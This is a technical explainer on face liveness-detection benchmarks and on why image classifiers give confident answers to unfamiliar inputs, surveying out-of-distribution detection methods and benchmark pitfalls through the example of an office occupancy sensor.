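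When set to reject 1% of live faces, four algorithms detected all 1,417 of these photographs, which is consistent with a true miss rate (APCER) of up to about 0.2%. But 35 of the 82 algorithms had an APCER above 50%, in some cases because they could not reach the 1% setting. Some other attacks were harder for all the algorithms. The best algorithm missed 13% of one kind of attack, which NIST did not disclose.

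Ngan and colleagues then cropped the photograph attacks to remove the edges of the print or tablet and the subject's hands. One algorithm that had missed no attacks now missed 22%, and another's miss rate rose from 1.6% to 60%. The best still missed only 0.5%. They write in their summary that errors rose for all algorithms, but their detailed results show that a few of the weaker ones improved. Many detectors had evidently been using the edges and hands, which are good evidence of an attack but may not be in the picture.

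The algorithms also made different errors from one another. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate ones gave better results than the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation attack. Video helped some algorithms, but that comparison included only 79 attack videos.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested attack detectors with volunteers and phones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes one test with 660 people, more than 1,200 attacks and 21 detectors. The median detector wrongly accepted 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts (its APCER), but the worst accepted 88%. Two active and two passive detectors stopped every attack of any kind.

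Active detection sometimes rejected real users. The median active system accepted live users 85% of the time, and the worst accepted them only 41% of the time. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system rejected no live users.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive detectors in a follow-up test met at least the minimum standard for accepting live users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That detector, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. The company says the next-best passive detector's APCER was eight times as high. These rates aren't broken down by type of attack, so they can't be compared directly with NIST's results for photographs.

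### What a room sensor could use

The office sensor would capture far less detail. The detectors of Lorenz, Feng and Yusuf and their colleagues all take a face crop, typically 224 pixels on a side. In an image 96 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a face 15 centimetres wide and four metres away is about three pixels across. Enlarging it to 224 pixels would not restore the texture of skin or paper. Recording the face at 224 pixels across would require an image about 6,900 pixels wide.

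Often the sensor would have no face to examine. NIST's subjects were cooperative and roughly centred in the image, with neutral expressions, but office workers look down, turn away or sit with only their legs in view. The builders would have to decide what the sensor should report when it finds no face. If it treated a missing face as a sign of a picture, as NIST's rule does, it would miss the woman at her desk even if the person classifier had recognised her legs. If it accepted the classifier's answer, a poster of someone seen from behind would still keep the heating on.

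A room sensor can't prompt people to blink or turn their heads either, so it can't use active detection. Size is another obstacle, because even DeepPixBiS, which is small for this field, has roughly three million weights, about three times as many as GhostBusters. Depth and infrared sensors transfer better because they don't depend on fine facial detail, but they have the weaknesses already described for glass, warm surfaces and people close to a wall.

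The office has one advantage over the bank because nobody hung the poster to deceive the sensor. But the same camera photographs the same poster all day, so a detector will probably be right about it nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. An APCER of 2% means that the detector accepted two attacks in a hundred as genuine, not that each poster has a 2% chance of being mistaken for a person in each picture. In a building with 50 different posters, it could mean that one poster is nearly always mistaken for a person and the heating in that room never turns down.

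The company could still test its sensor the way this field tests its detectors. It could record people and posters in several offices, train on all but one, test on the office left out, and report misses and false alarms separately. It would need many posters, because even if the sensor correctly rejected ten it had never seen, its true false alarm rate for posters could be as high as 26%, the upper 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 unseen posters with no errors.

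## Why unfamiliar objects can get confident answers

A mobile app for diagnosing plant diseases gave good results on leaves, but when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard, it reported a damaged crop. Warden, who was working with the app's developers, writes that such results shock most people but not computer vision researchers. He had seen the problem before at Jetpac, a company whose demonstration phones ran AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet. People pointed the phones at their own faces and got answers like "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". ImageNet had no category for people, but most of its photographs of masks and seat belts included faces. The network labeled a plate "toilet seat" because that was the closest category it had for a white circle.

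The coat in the third office causes a similar error, although the sensor's classifier has an answer that the plant app lacked, "no person".

### Sharing out the probability

The plant app's network could only choose among the classes it had learned. This is the closed-world assumption, that every picture shows one of the known classes. The softmax function builds it into the output. With K classes and raw scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of class k is

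p_k = e^(s_k) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 for any picture, so the largest is always at least 1/K. With two classes, the larger one is at least 50%, even if the picture belongs to neither class.

Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 6 and 3 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and so do scores of −3 and −6. The first pair might come from a clear picture of a diseased leaf, and the second from a picture of a keyboard that matches both classes badly, but one slightly better than the other. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that researchers have known about this problem almost since softmax came into use.

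### What a "no person" class can cover

The classifier learns "no person" from a limited set of pictures, although the label should cover everything in the world except people. Dhamija and colleagues divide the things a network should reject into known unknowns, which appear among its training examples, and unknown unknowns, which don't. For the office sensor, empty desks and pot plants are probably known unknowns, while the coat on its stand is an unknown unknown.

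They illustrated the difference with a network that reads handwritten digits. After training on digits alone, the network gave most characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a high probability of being some digit. They then added a background class trained on handwritten letters. Most Devanagari characters fell into that class, but many still overlapped with the digits, some with high probabilities.

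Training a classifier to be unsure about random noise can make it less confident on some unfamiliar pictures but not others. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on ten kinds of object and also taught it to give all ten equal probability when the picture was blurred random noise. Its average confidence on noise was 10%, compared with 82.5% for a network without the extra training. The extra training lowered confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80.0% to 32.7%, but barely changed it on photographs of classrooms, from 73.8% to 73.5%.

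Warden lists further difficulties with an "unknown" class. Developers have to decide which objects to include and how many pictures of each. Objects that closely resemble a wanted class are a particular problem, because adding them can make the classifier label real examples of that class "unknown". If the sensor's engineers added many pictures of coats on stands to the "no person" class, the classifier might start to miss employees in long coats who have their backs to the camera.

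For the plant app, he suggests a separate model that first checks whether the picture contains leaves. The keyboard would fail that check, and the app could report that it had found no crop. A similar check for the sensor might test whether the picture shows an office, but the picture with the coat would pass.

### The coat and the keyboard in the toy scorer

Suppose the coat fills 20 cells of the toy scorer's grid. Its collar, sleeves and folds look a good deal like a clothed person, so each cell has an evidence value of 0.7. Then

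s = 10 × (20 × 0.7)/49 − 2 = 0.86

p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.86)) = 0.70

and the sensor reports a person. The evidence in each cell could drop to 0.5 and the answer would still be "person".

If an image shows a keyboard on an otherwise bare desk and no cell resembles part of a person, p is 0.12, the same as for a bare room, and the toy classifier outputs "no person" with 88% confidence. The answer is correct, but the keyboard contributed nothing to it. The whole score comes from the constant term of −2, called the bias, so any other object that doesn't resemble part of a person would get the same score.

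Neither object was in the training photographs, but only one causes a false alarm. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes the same two outcomes for object detectors, which may report an unknown object as a known class or ignore it. The toy's score measures resemblance to people, and an unfamiliar object can have familiar parts.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, write that existing methods for recognising novelty rely on the absence of familiar features. By that test, the keyboard is novel and the coat much less so. The researchers also propose that networks discard useful evidence, because training gives small weights to features that don't help to separate the known classes. The hook of a coat hanger, for example, might get a small weight. It would be a good sign that nobody is wearing the coat, but a classifier trained without coat hangers would have had no examples from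 which to learn this.

A rule that rejects uncertain answers won't reliably catch such objects. *Learning and the Unknown* argues that unknown inputs may not look uncertain to a learning system. If the coat's cells had evidence of 1 instead of 0.7, the toy would classify it as a person with 89% confidence.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that, in a common type of network called a ReLU network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

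For a given picture, some of these units are on and the others output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Each pattern applies within one region of the space of possible inputs. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside.

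Take a picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The scaled pictures lie along a straight line from the origin. That line can't leave a convex region and return to it later, so it passes through a finite number of regions and stays in the last one for ever. There, the score of class k is

s_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The lead of the highest-scoring class over every other class grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. The proof excludes a negligible set of directions in which classes tie. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

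The toy model can show the effect if its evidence may exceed 1. Suppose an object fills one cell, so that m = 1/49, and scaling the picture by α multiplies the evidence by α. Then s = 10α/49 − 2. The probability of a person is 0.14 at α = 1, 0.51 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 50, although the object's shape stays the same.

The theorem doesn't determine which class receives the high confidence. A person classifier could correctly label a strange input "no person" with near-total confidence. But if it assigns the wrong label with the same confidence, no confidence threshold will catch the error.

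Real pictures have a maximum brightness, so α can't grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to them. They tested the idea on random noise, using networks trained on four collections of small images. The typical scaling needed for 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 times for a digit classifier to 28.1 times for a house-number classifier. They then reduced every value above the permitted maximum to that maximum, to make the images valid again. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images. Limits on brightness therefore don't prevent confident answers on meaningless images, although an office camera is unlikely to record anything like scaled noise.

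The theorem does not apply to some designs. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this keeps all later scores within bounds. Batch normalisation may not keep them within bounds, because it rescales by amounts fixed during training. MobileNets, the family that includes the Silicon Labs classifier, normally use batch normalisation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved for infinitely wide networks that a single layer of layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded for any input. A bounded score can still be wrong, so layer normalisation would not correct the answer for the coat.

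Rashid and colleagues propose adding a class for unfamiliar inputs whose score depends on the squares of the features. Far from the training data, the squares grow faster than the ordinary classes' scores, so the extra class eventually has the highest score. They also train the class on a separate set of unfamiliar images, because the squares guarantee this result only far from the training data.

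### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs of their networks tended to move towards a constant. That constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input,

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ loss(f, yᵢ)

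which is the single output f with the smallest average loss over the N training labels. For a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss, the best constant is each class's share of the training labels.

The researchers used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text.

| Training data | Less familiar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | The same kinds with noise, blur and other corruptions |
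| ImageNet, 200 categories | Sketches and pictures in other artistic styles |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Subtypes absent from training |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Subtypes absent from training |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

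To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The better it did this, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to shrinking features. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds biases. Training tunes the weights to combinations of features in the training data. The features of an unfamiliar picture tend to match those combinations less well, so the product is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. Near the output, the picture has little influence and the biases make up most of the score.

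They tested both parts of this explanation. In networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, the features in later layers shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, so that the output depended only on the remaining biases, it was close to the best constant. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests how the biases come to produce this constant. Networks learn the average answer early in training, before they learn much about individual inputs, and the bias terms drive this early learning.

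Other papers also report smaller features for unfamiliar inputs, including *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025). Dhamija and colleagues saw the same tendency in their digit network, but the features of known and unknown characters overlapped.

The evidence for the drift applies better to the legs than to the coat, because all eight tests involved covariate shift, in which the original labels still apply. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified, which may have exaggerated the trend. Hein and colleagues' results include new kinds of object, for which the drift was far from complete. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test set and between 74% and 80% on four unfamiliar collections, where a full return to the constant would have given 10%.

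### What the constant would be for the sensor

If half the training images contain people, as in Wake Vision, the best constant prediction is p = 0.5. A picture with no useful evidence then scores at the usual threshold, so slight evidence either way decides the answer. If only 5% of the training images contain people, the best constant is 0.05, and the network answers "no person" with 95% confidence when it has almost no evidence from the picture. That answer would be right for a keyboard on an empty desk but wrong for legs whose features had faded.

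A constant guess of q corresponds to a bias of ln(q/(1 − q)). The toy's bias of −2 would suit a training set with people in 12% of the images. The table shows the toy's probability of "person" when only the bias changes, whereas retraining a real network would change its other weights too.

| People in training images | Bias | Keyboard, no evidence | Legs, five full cells | Coat, 20 cells at 0.7 |
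|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 12% | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

No choice of bias, like no choice of threshold, lets the toy model classify both the coat and the legs correctly, because the coat provides more person-evidence than the legs do. At the highest bias, the model detects the legs but also classifies the coat as a person with near certainty. At the lowest, it narrowly rejects the coat but misses the legs.

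Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the constant guess is a cautious action. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess at any class has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best blind choice is to decline. These networks declined more often as pictures became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined.

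For the sensor, the result would depend on the share of people in the training data. With 50% people, either answer scores −1.5 on average, so declining is better. With 5%, answering "no person" scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 on average, so a network that fell back on its constant answer would report an empty room instead of declining.

### Why both results can be true

In the toy model, multiplying a picture's pixel values by α also multiplies its evidence by α, so s = 10αm − 2. Hein and colleagues keep the picture's content fixed and let α grow without limit, so any evidence eventually outweighs the bias. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the content changes while the pixels stay within their normal range. The network then usually recognises less, so m falls and the bias has more influence on the score. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis also limits the size of the inputs, so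 it doesn't contradict a theorem about unlimited scaling.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that each result is correct in its own setting. Part of their explanation is that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit, whereas the raw output of a network that predicts a quantity can. This is incomplete, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax probabilities, which approach 1 as the raw scores grow. Rocha and colleagues also mention normalisation, but Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with and without it. The difference between scaling a picture and changing its content explains more than either of these factors.

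Rocha and colleagues add that drifting towards a constant can be more dangerous than giving an extreme value, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. If the sensor's constant is "no person" at 95%, a manager reading its log cannot tell an uninformed guess from a well-founded answer.

The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened by accident in a network that estimated age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels moved them away, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. The coat's cloth may have a similar effect on the person classifier.

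### Fooling images and ImageNet-O

Researchers had produced confident errors on valid images years before these explanations. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures by repeatedly changing them at random and keeping the versions that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier was at least 99.99% confident about pictures that looked like static. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but when the method favoured regular patterns, AlexNet's median confidence across the thousand ImageNet categories reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

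Many of these "fooling images" contained real features of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Some repeated the same element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. The toy scorer would behave the same way, because each copy adds evidence.

The researchers also tried adding a class for fooling images. For the digit classifier, 15 rounds of breeding new images and retraining gave no protection. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut its median confidence in newly bred images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that the patterned images were easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The extra class helped against more images of the same sort, which is much easier than covering every object that might turn up in an office.

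Most fooling images would not appear in an ordinary room. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for unedited photographs with a similar effect. They took a larger version of ImageNet, removed all images in the thousand standard categories, and kept the remaining images that ResNet-50 assigned to a standard category with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear images by hand to form ImageNet-O.

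They then ranked these images together with ordinary ones by lack of confidence and measured how well the ranking separated the two groups. A perfect ranking would score 100% and a random one about 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, as expected, because the researchers had chosen images that misled it. The larger ResNet-152 scored only 18.0%, and the transformer DeiT-base scored 24.8%, so the images also misled networks that weren't used to select them. But since the collection leaves out every picture that ResNet-50 handled well, these scores don't show how often an unfamiliar object gets a confident answer in ordinary use.

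Later work found mistakes in the tests themselves. *In or Out?* (2023) examined collections of supposedly unfamiliar pictures used to test ImageNet networks, and reports that most of the collections contained objects from the thousand known categories. Networks that correctly recognised those objects were scored as wrong. The paper introduced a replacement, NINCO, made up of 5,879 images checked one by one. The supposedly familiar images contain errors too. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found 2,597 that belonged to none of the thousand categories.

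An office test could go wrong in the same way. A photograph of a coat stand might also show a colleague in the background or a face reflected in a window, in which case "person" would be the correct output.

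## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to let the office sensor answer "unknown" instead of "person" when an object, such as the coat, is unlike anything in its training photographs. The detector scores how unfamiliar each picture is, and the system declines to answer if the score reaches a threshold. Most detectors calculate this score from the outputs or features of a trained classifier, so engineers can add one without retraining the classifier.

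Many researchers treat detecting unfamiliar inputs as the same task as open-set recognition, in which a classifier must name objects of known classes and reject all others. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper also introduced the score that later methods still use as a baseline.

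### Low confidence as a warning

The score is the maximum softmax probability,

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

which is simply the classifier's confidence in its own answer. A low value counts as a sign that picture x is unfamiliar. The 2016 experiments found that unfamiliar and misclassified pictures tended to have lower values than correctly classified ones, but the plant app's keyboard is a reminder that this is only a tendency.

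A person classifier with a single logit s has only two probabilities, p and 1 − p. The larger of them is

max(p, 1 − p) = 1/(1 + e^(−|s|))

so the confidence depends only on how far s is from 0. In the toy scorer, the coat's evidence adds up to 14 and gives a confidence of 0.70. A real person whose head and shoulders fill 14 cells with evidence 1 has the same total, and therefore the same logit and the same confidence. No threshold can flag the coat without also flagging this person. The same is true of any other score calculated from s alone, because the two pictures have become the same number. Low confidence means that the evidence is close to the amount at which the answer changes, and an ordinary picture of a distant or badly lit person can have that amount too.

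### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures and usually report one or both of two measures. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, if three familiar pictures score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, there are six ways to pair a familiar picture with an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

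AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests, defines FPR95 differently. It counts unfamiliar pictures as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The FPR95 figures below use the first definition.

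A sensor that takes one picture a minute takes about 10,000 a week. If 100 of those show something unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% accepts 30 of them and flags the other 70. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar pictures, or 495. Only 70 of the 565 flagged pictures, about 12%, show something unfamiliar.

Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise mostly false alarms at the same threshold. It would flag all 100 unfamiliar pictures but also 495 familiar ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right. To catch 70 unfamiliar pictures and have half its flags be right, a detector would have to accept 99.3% of familiar pictures. Its FPR95 does not show how many unfamiliar pictures it would catch at that setting.

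### Energy

Softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. For raw scores s₁ to s_K, the energy in its simplest form is

E(x) = −ln Σₖ e^(sₖ)

and a high energy counts as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. Raw scores of 6 and 3 give an energy of −6.05, while scores of −3 and −6, which give the same softmax probabilities, have an energy of 2.95.

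Confidence (MSP) and energy (E) are related by ln MSP = s_max + E, where s_max is the highest raw score. A familiar picture usually has a higher s_max and a lower energy than an unfamiliar one, so adding the two partly cancels the difference between the pictures. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

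Across six collections of unfamiliar pictures, replacing confidence with energy lowered this network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the collections, textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar pictures. But adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy without changing the training loss, so the loss does not fix the overall energy level. The method relies on familiar pictures having larger raw scores in practice. Kang and colleagues found that features shrink on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests why familiar pictures often have larger scores. The exceptions they found, such as speckled faces, suggest where energy might fail.

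Energy-based detection needs at least two independent raw scores. A single logit s is equivalent to a score of s for "person" and a fixed 0 for "no person", so the negative energy is ln(1 + e^s), which rises with s. In the toy scorer, the negative energy is 0.13 for a bare room, 0.32 for the legs, 1.21 for the coat and 3.15 for a full body. Lower values are taken to mean less familiar inputs, so an ordinary empty room would be the most unfamiliar of the four.

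### Distance from the training pictures

Other detectors use the list of features just before the last layer, such as the 256 averaged features in the Silicon Labs network. They measure how far a new picture's features z are from those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average features μ_c of each class c:

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a picture is 2 away from the average in each, the distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 1 + 16 = 17, with 16 coming from the feature that varies less.

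Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the formula assumes each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud and all the clouds have similar shapes. A person classifier is likely to violate these assumptions. Its "no person" class contains kitchens, beaches and parked cars, so their average may not resemble any real picture.

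A nearest-neighbour detector makes no such assumption. It stores the features of the training pictures and measures the distance from the new picture to the closest of them, or to several of the closest. The stored features can take up far more memory than a microcontroller has. At one byte per feature, storing 256 features for each of the 1.25 million pictures in Wake Vision's smaller training set would take 320 MB. A microcontroller with 256 KB of working memory could hold the features of about a thousand pictures, even if it stored nothing else. By comparison, the Mahalanobis matrix would need about 64 KB, a quarter of the size of Espressif's person classifier.

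As a compromise, Yahiaoui and colleagues sort each class's training pictures into clusters and store only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. The simplest form of their score is the number of features in a new picture that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster.

All these methods depend on features that the classifier learned for another purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell them apart. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A person classifier's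 features for worn and hanging coats could overlap in the same way.

### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar pictures to the training set and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. The total loss is

L = (average loss on labelled pictures) + α × (average loss on outliers)

where the target for each outlier is equal probability for every class and α sets how much the outliers count. With two classes, the loss on an outlier is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. This makes sense for a network that names objects and has no true name for a coat. An occupancy sensor does have a true label for it, so its engineers could put pictures of coats in the "no person" class and get a usable answer instead of a hesitant one.

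Results on standard tests can look excellent. For the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues used, outlier exposure gave an average FPR95 of 8.5%. Training the network to assign low energy to familiar pictures and high energy to outliers gave 3.3%. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small images gathered from the web.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution of the energy-based method is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training pictures from the particular outliers used. How well the method works on other objects depends on how similar they are to those outliers.

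In a small experiment that shows this limitation, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for unfamiliar objects whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class. It did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. Similarly, a classifier trained on people and empty desks may label a coat as a person because a coat looks more like a person than like an empty desk.

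Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on familiar objects. In another of their experiments, it improved detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects. Legs under a desk are an unusual view of a familiar thing, so training meant to deal with coats could make the classifier miss more seated people.

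### What the benchmarks show

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on every collection of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), pictures. They tested separately on near-OOD pictures, which are hard to distinguish from the familiar ones, and far-OOD pictures, which are easier. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, a bottle would be near-OOD and a page of handwritten digits would be far-OOD.

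Earlier researchers sometimes tuned a detector's settings on the same pictures they used for the final test. Zhang and colleagues cite as an example *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which reported a drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. OpenOOD v1.5 instead sets aside separate pictures for tuning and requires outliers used in training to come from different categories than those in the test.

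Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used these rules in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* to test whether a different training loss would help. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with each of four losses. Cross-entropy is the usual logarithmic loss. Prototype loss pulls each picture's features towards a typical example of its class. Average precision loss rewards ranking the right pictures highest for each class. Triplet loss pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes pictures of different classes apart. The table gives AUROC on near and far unfamiliar pictures.

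| Training loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. Triplet loss did slightly better with ten classes but much worse with 200. With 200 classes, its accuracy on familiar pictures was also only 68%, compared with 87% for cross-entropy. Each loss was paired with its own way of scoring unfamiliarity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the results suggest that an engineer has little to gain from replacing cross-entropy, the usual choice.

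The hardest test so far is *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which came from re-examining the 2,597 images left over from the relabelling of ImageNet. Of these, 962 did show a known category and 980 were too ambiguous to settle. The remaining 655 images, which show 522 kinds of object, became the benchmark. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The benchmark images closely resemble familiar pictures because people had once accepted each one as an example of a known category.

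The next table shows results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the compared networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each collection, it gives the result from the best of 21 detectors on that collection.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 95.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
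| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Its FPR95 is 3.8 times as high as NINCO's. The sample is small, but the margin of error is below four points, far too little to explain the gap. The last two rows also show that AUROC alone can mislead, since Fi-ImageNet-1k has a slightly better AUROC than IN1k-OOD, yet the detector accepts a much larger share of its pictures at the usual threshold.

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because an installer has to choose one before knowing which unfamiliar objects will appear. They also come from networks hundreds of times larger than a microcontroller could run. The coat probably belongs with the harder collections, since it looks so much like a clothed person.

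### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Researchers train some detectors on examples of unfamiliar pictures. The usual check is to train the detector on half of an unfamiliar collection and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, argue that this check can't expose a detector that has merely learned to recognise the collection. They compared it with a stricter check, in which they trained the detector on several unfamiliar collections and tested it on a different one. The table gives average AUROC.

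| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting weights for all the features appeared to add almost ten points, but only a quarter of that gain remained on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, it appeared to add nearly 14 points but made the detector six points worse than one with no fitting.

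Lee and Kang derived a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the shift from the average features of familiar pictures to the average features of the unfamiliar collection in the test, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other collections. For a detector that adds up weighted features, the separation lost on moving to the new collection is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

The detector loses no separation if all unfamiliar collections lie in the same direction from the familiar pictures (θ = 0), and loses all of it if the new collection lies at a right angle to the others. On ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

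The common practice of choosing a single constant on a collection reserved for that purpose produced no false gain on either benchmark. But if a company photographed 500 coat stands in its own showroom, fitted a detector on half the photographs and tested it on the rest, the detector could score well by recognizing the showroom rather than the coat stands. The company would need to keep all the photographs from some buildings out of the fitting and test on those, as it would when testing posters.

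### The wrong question

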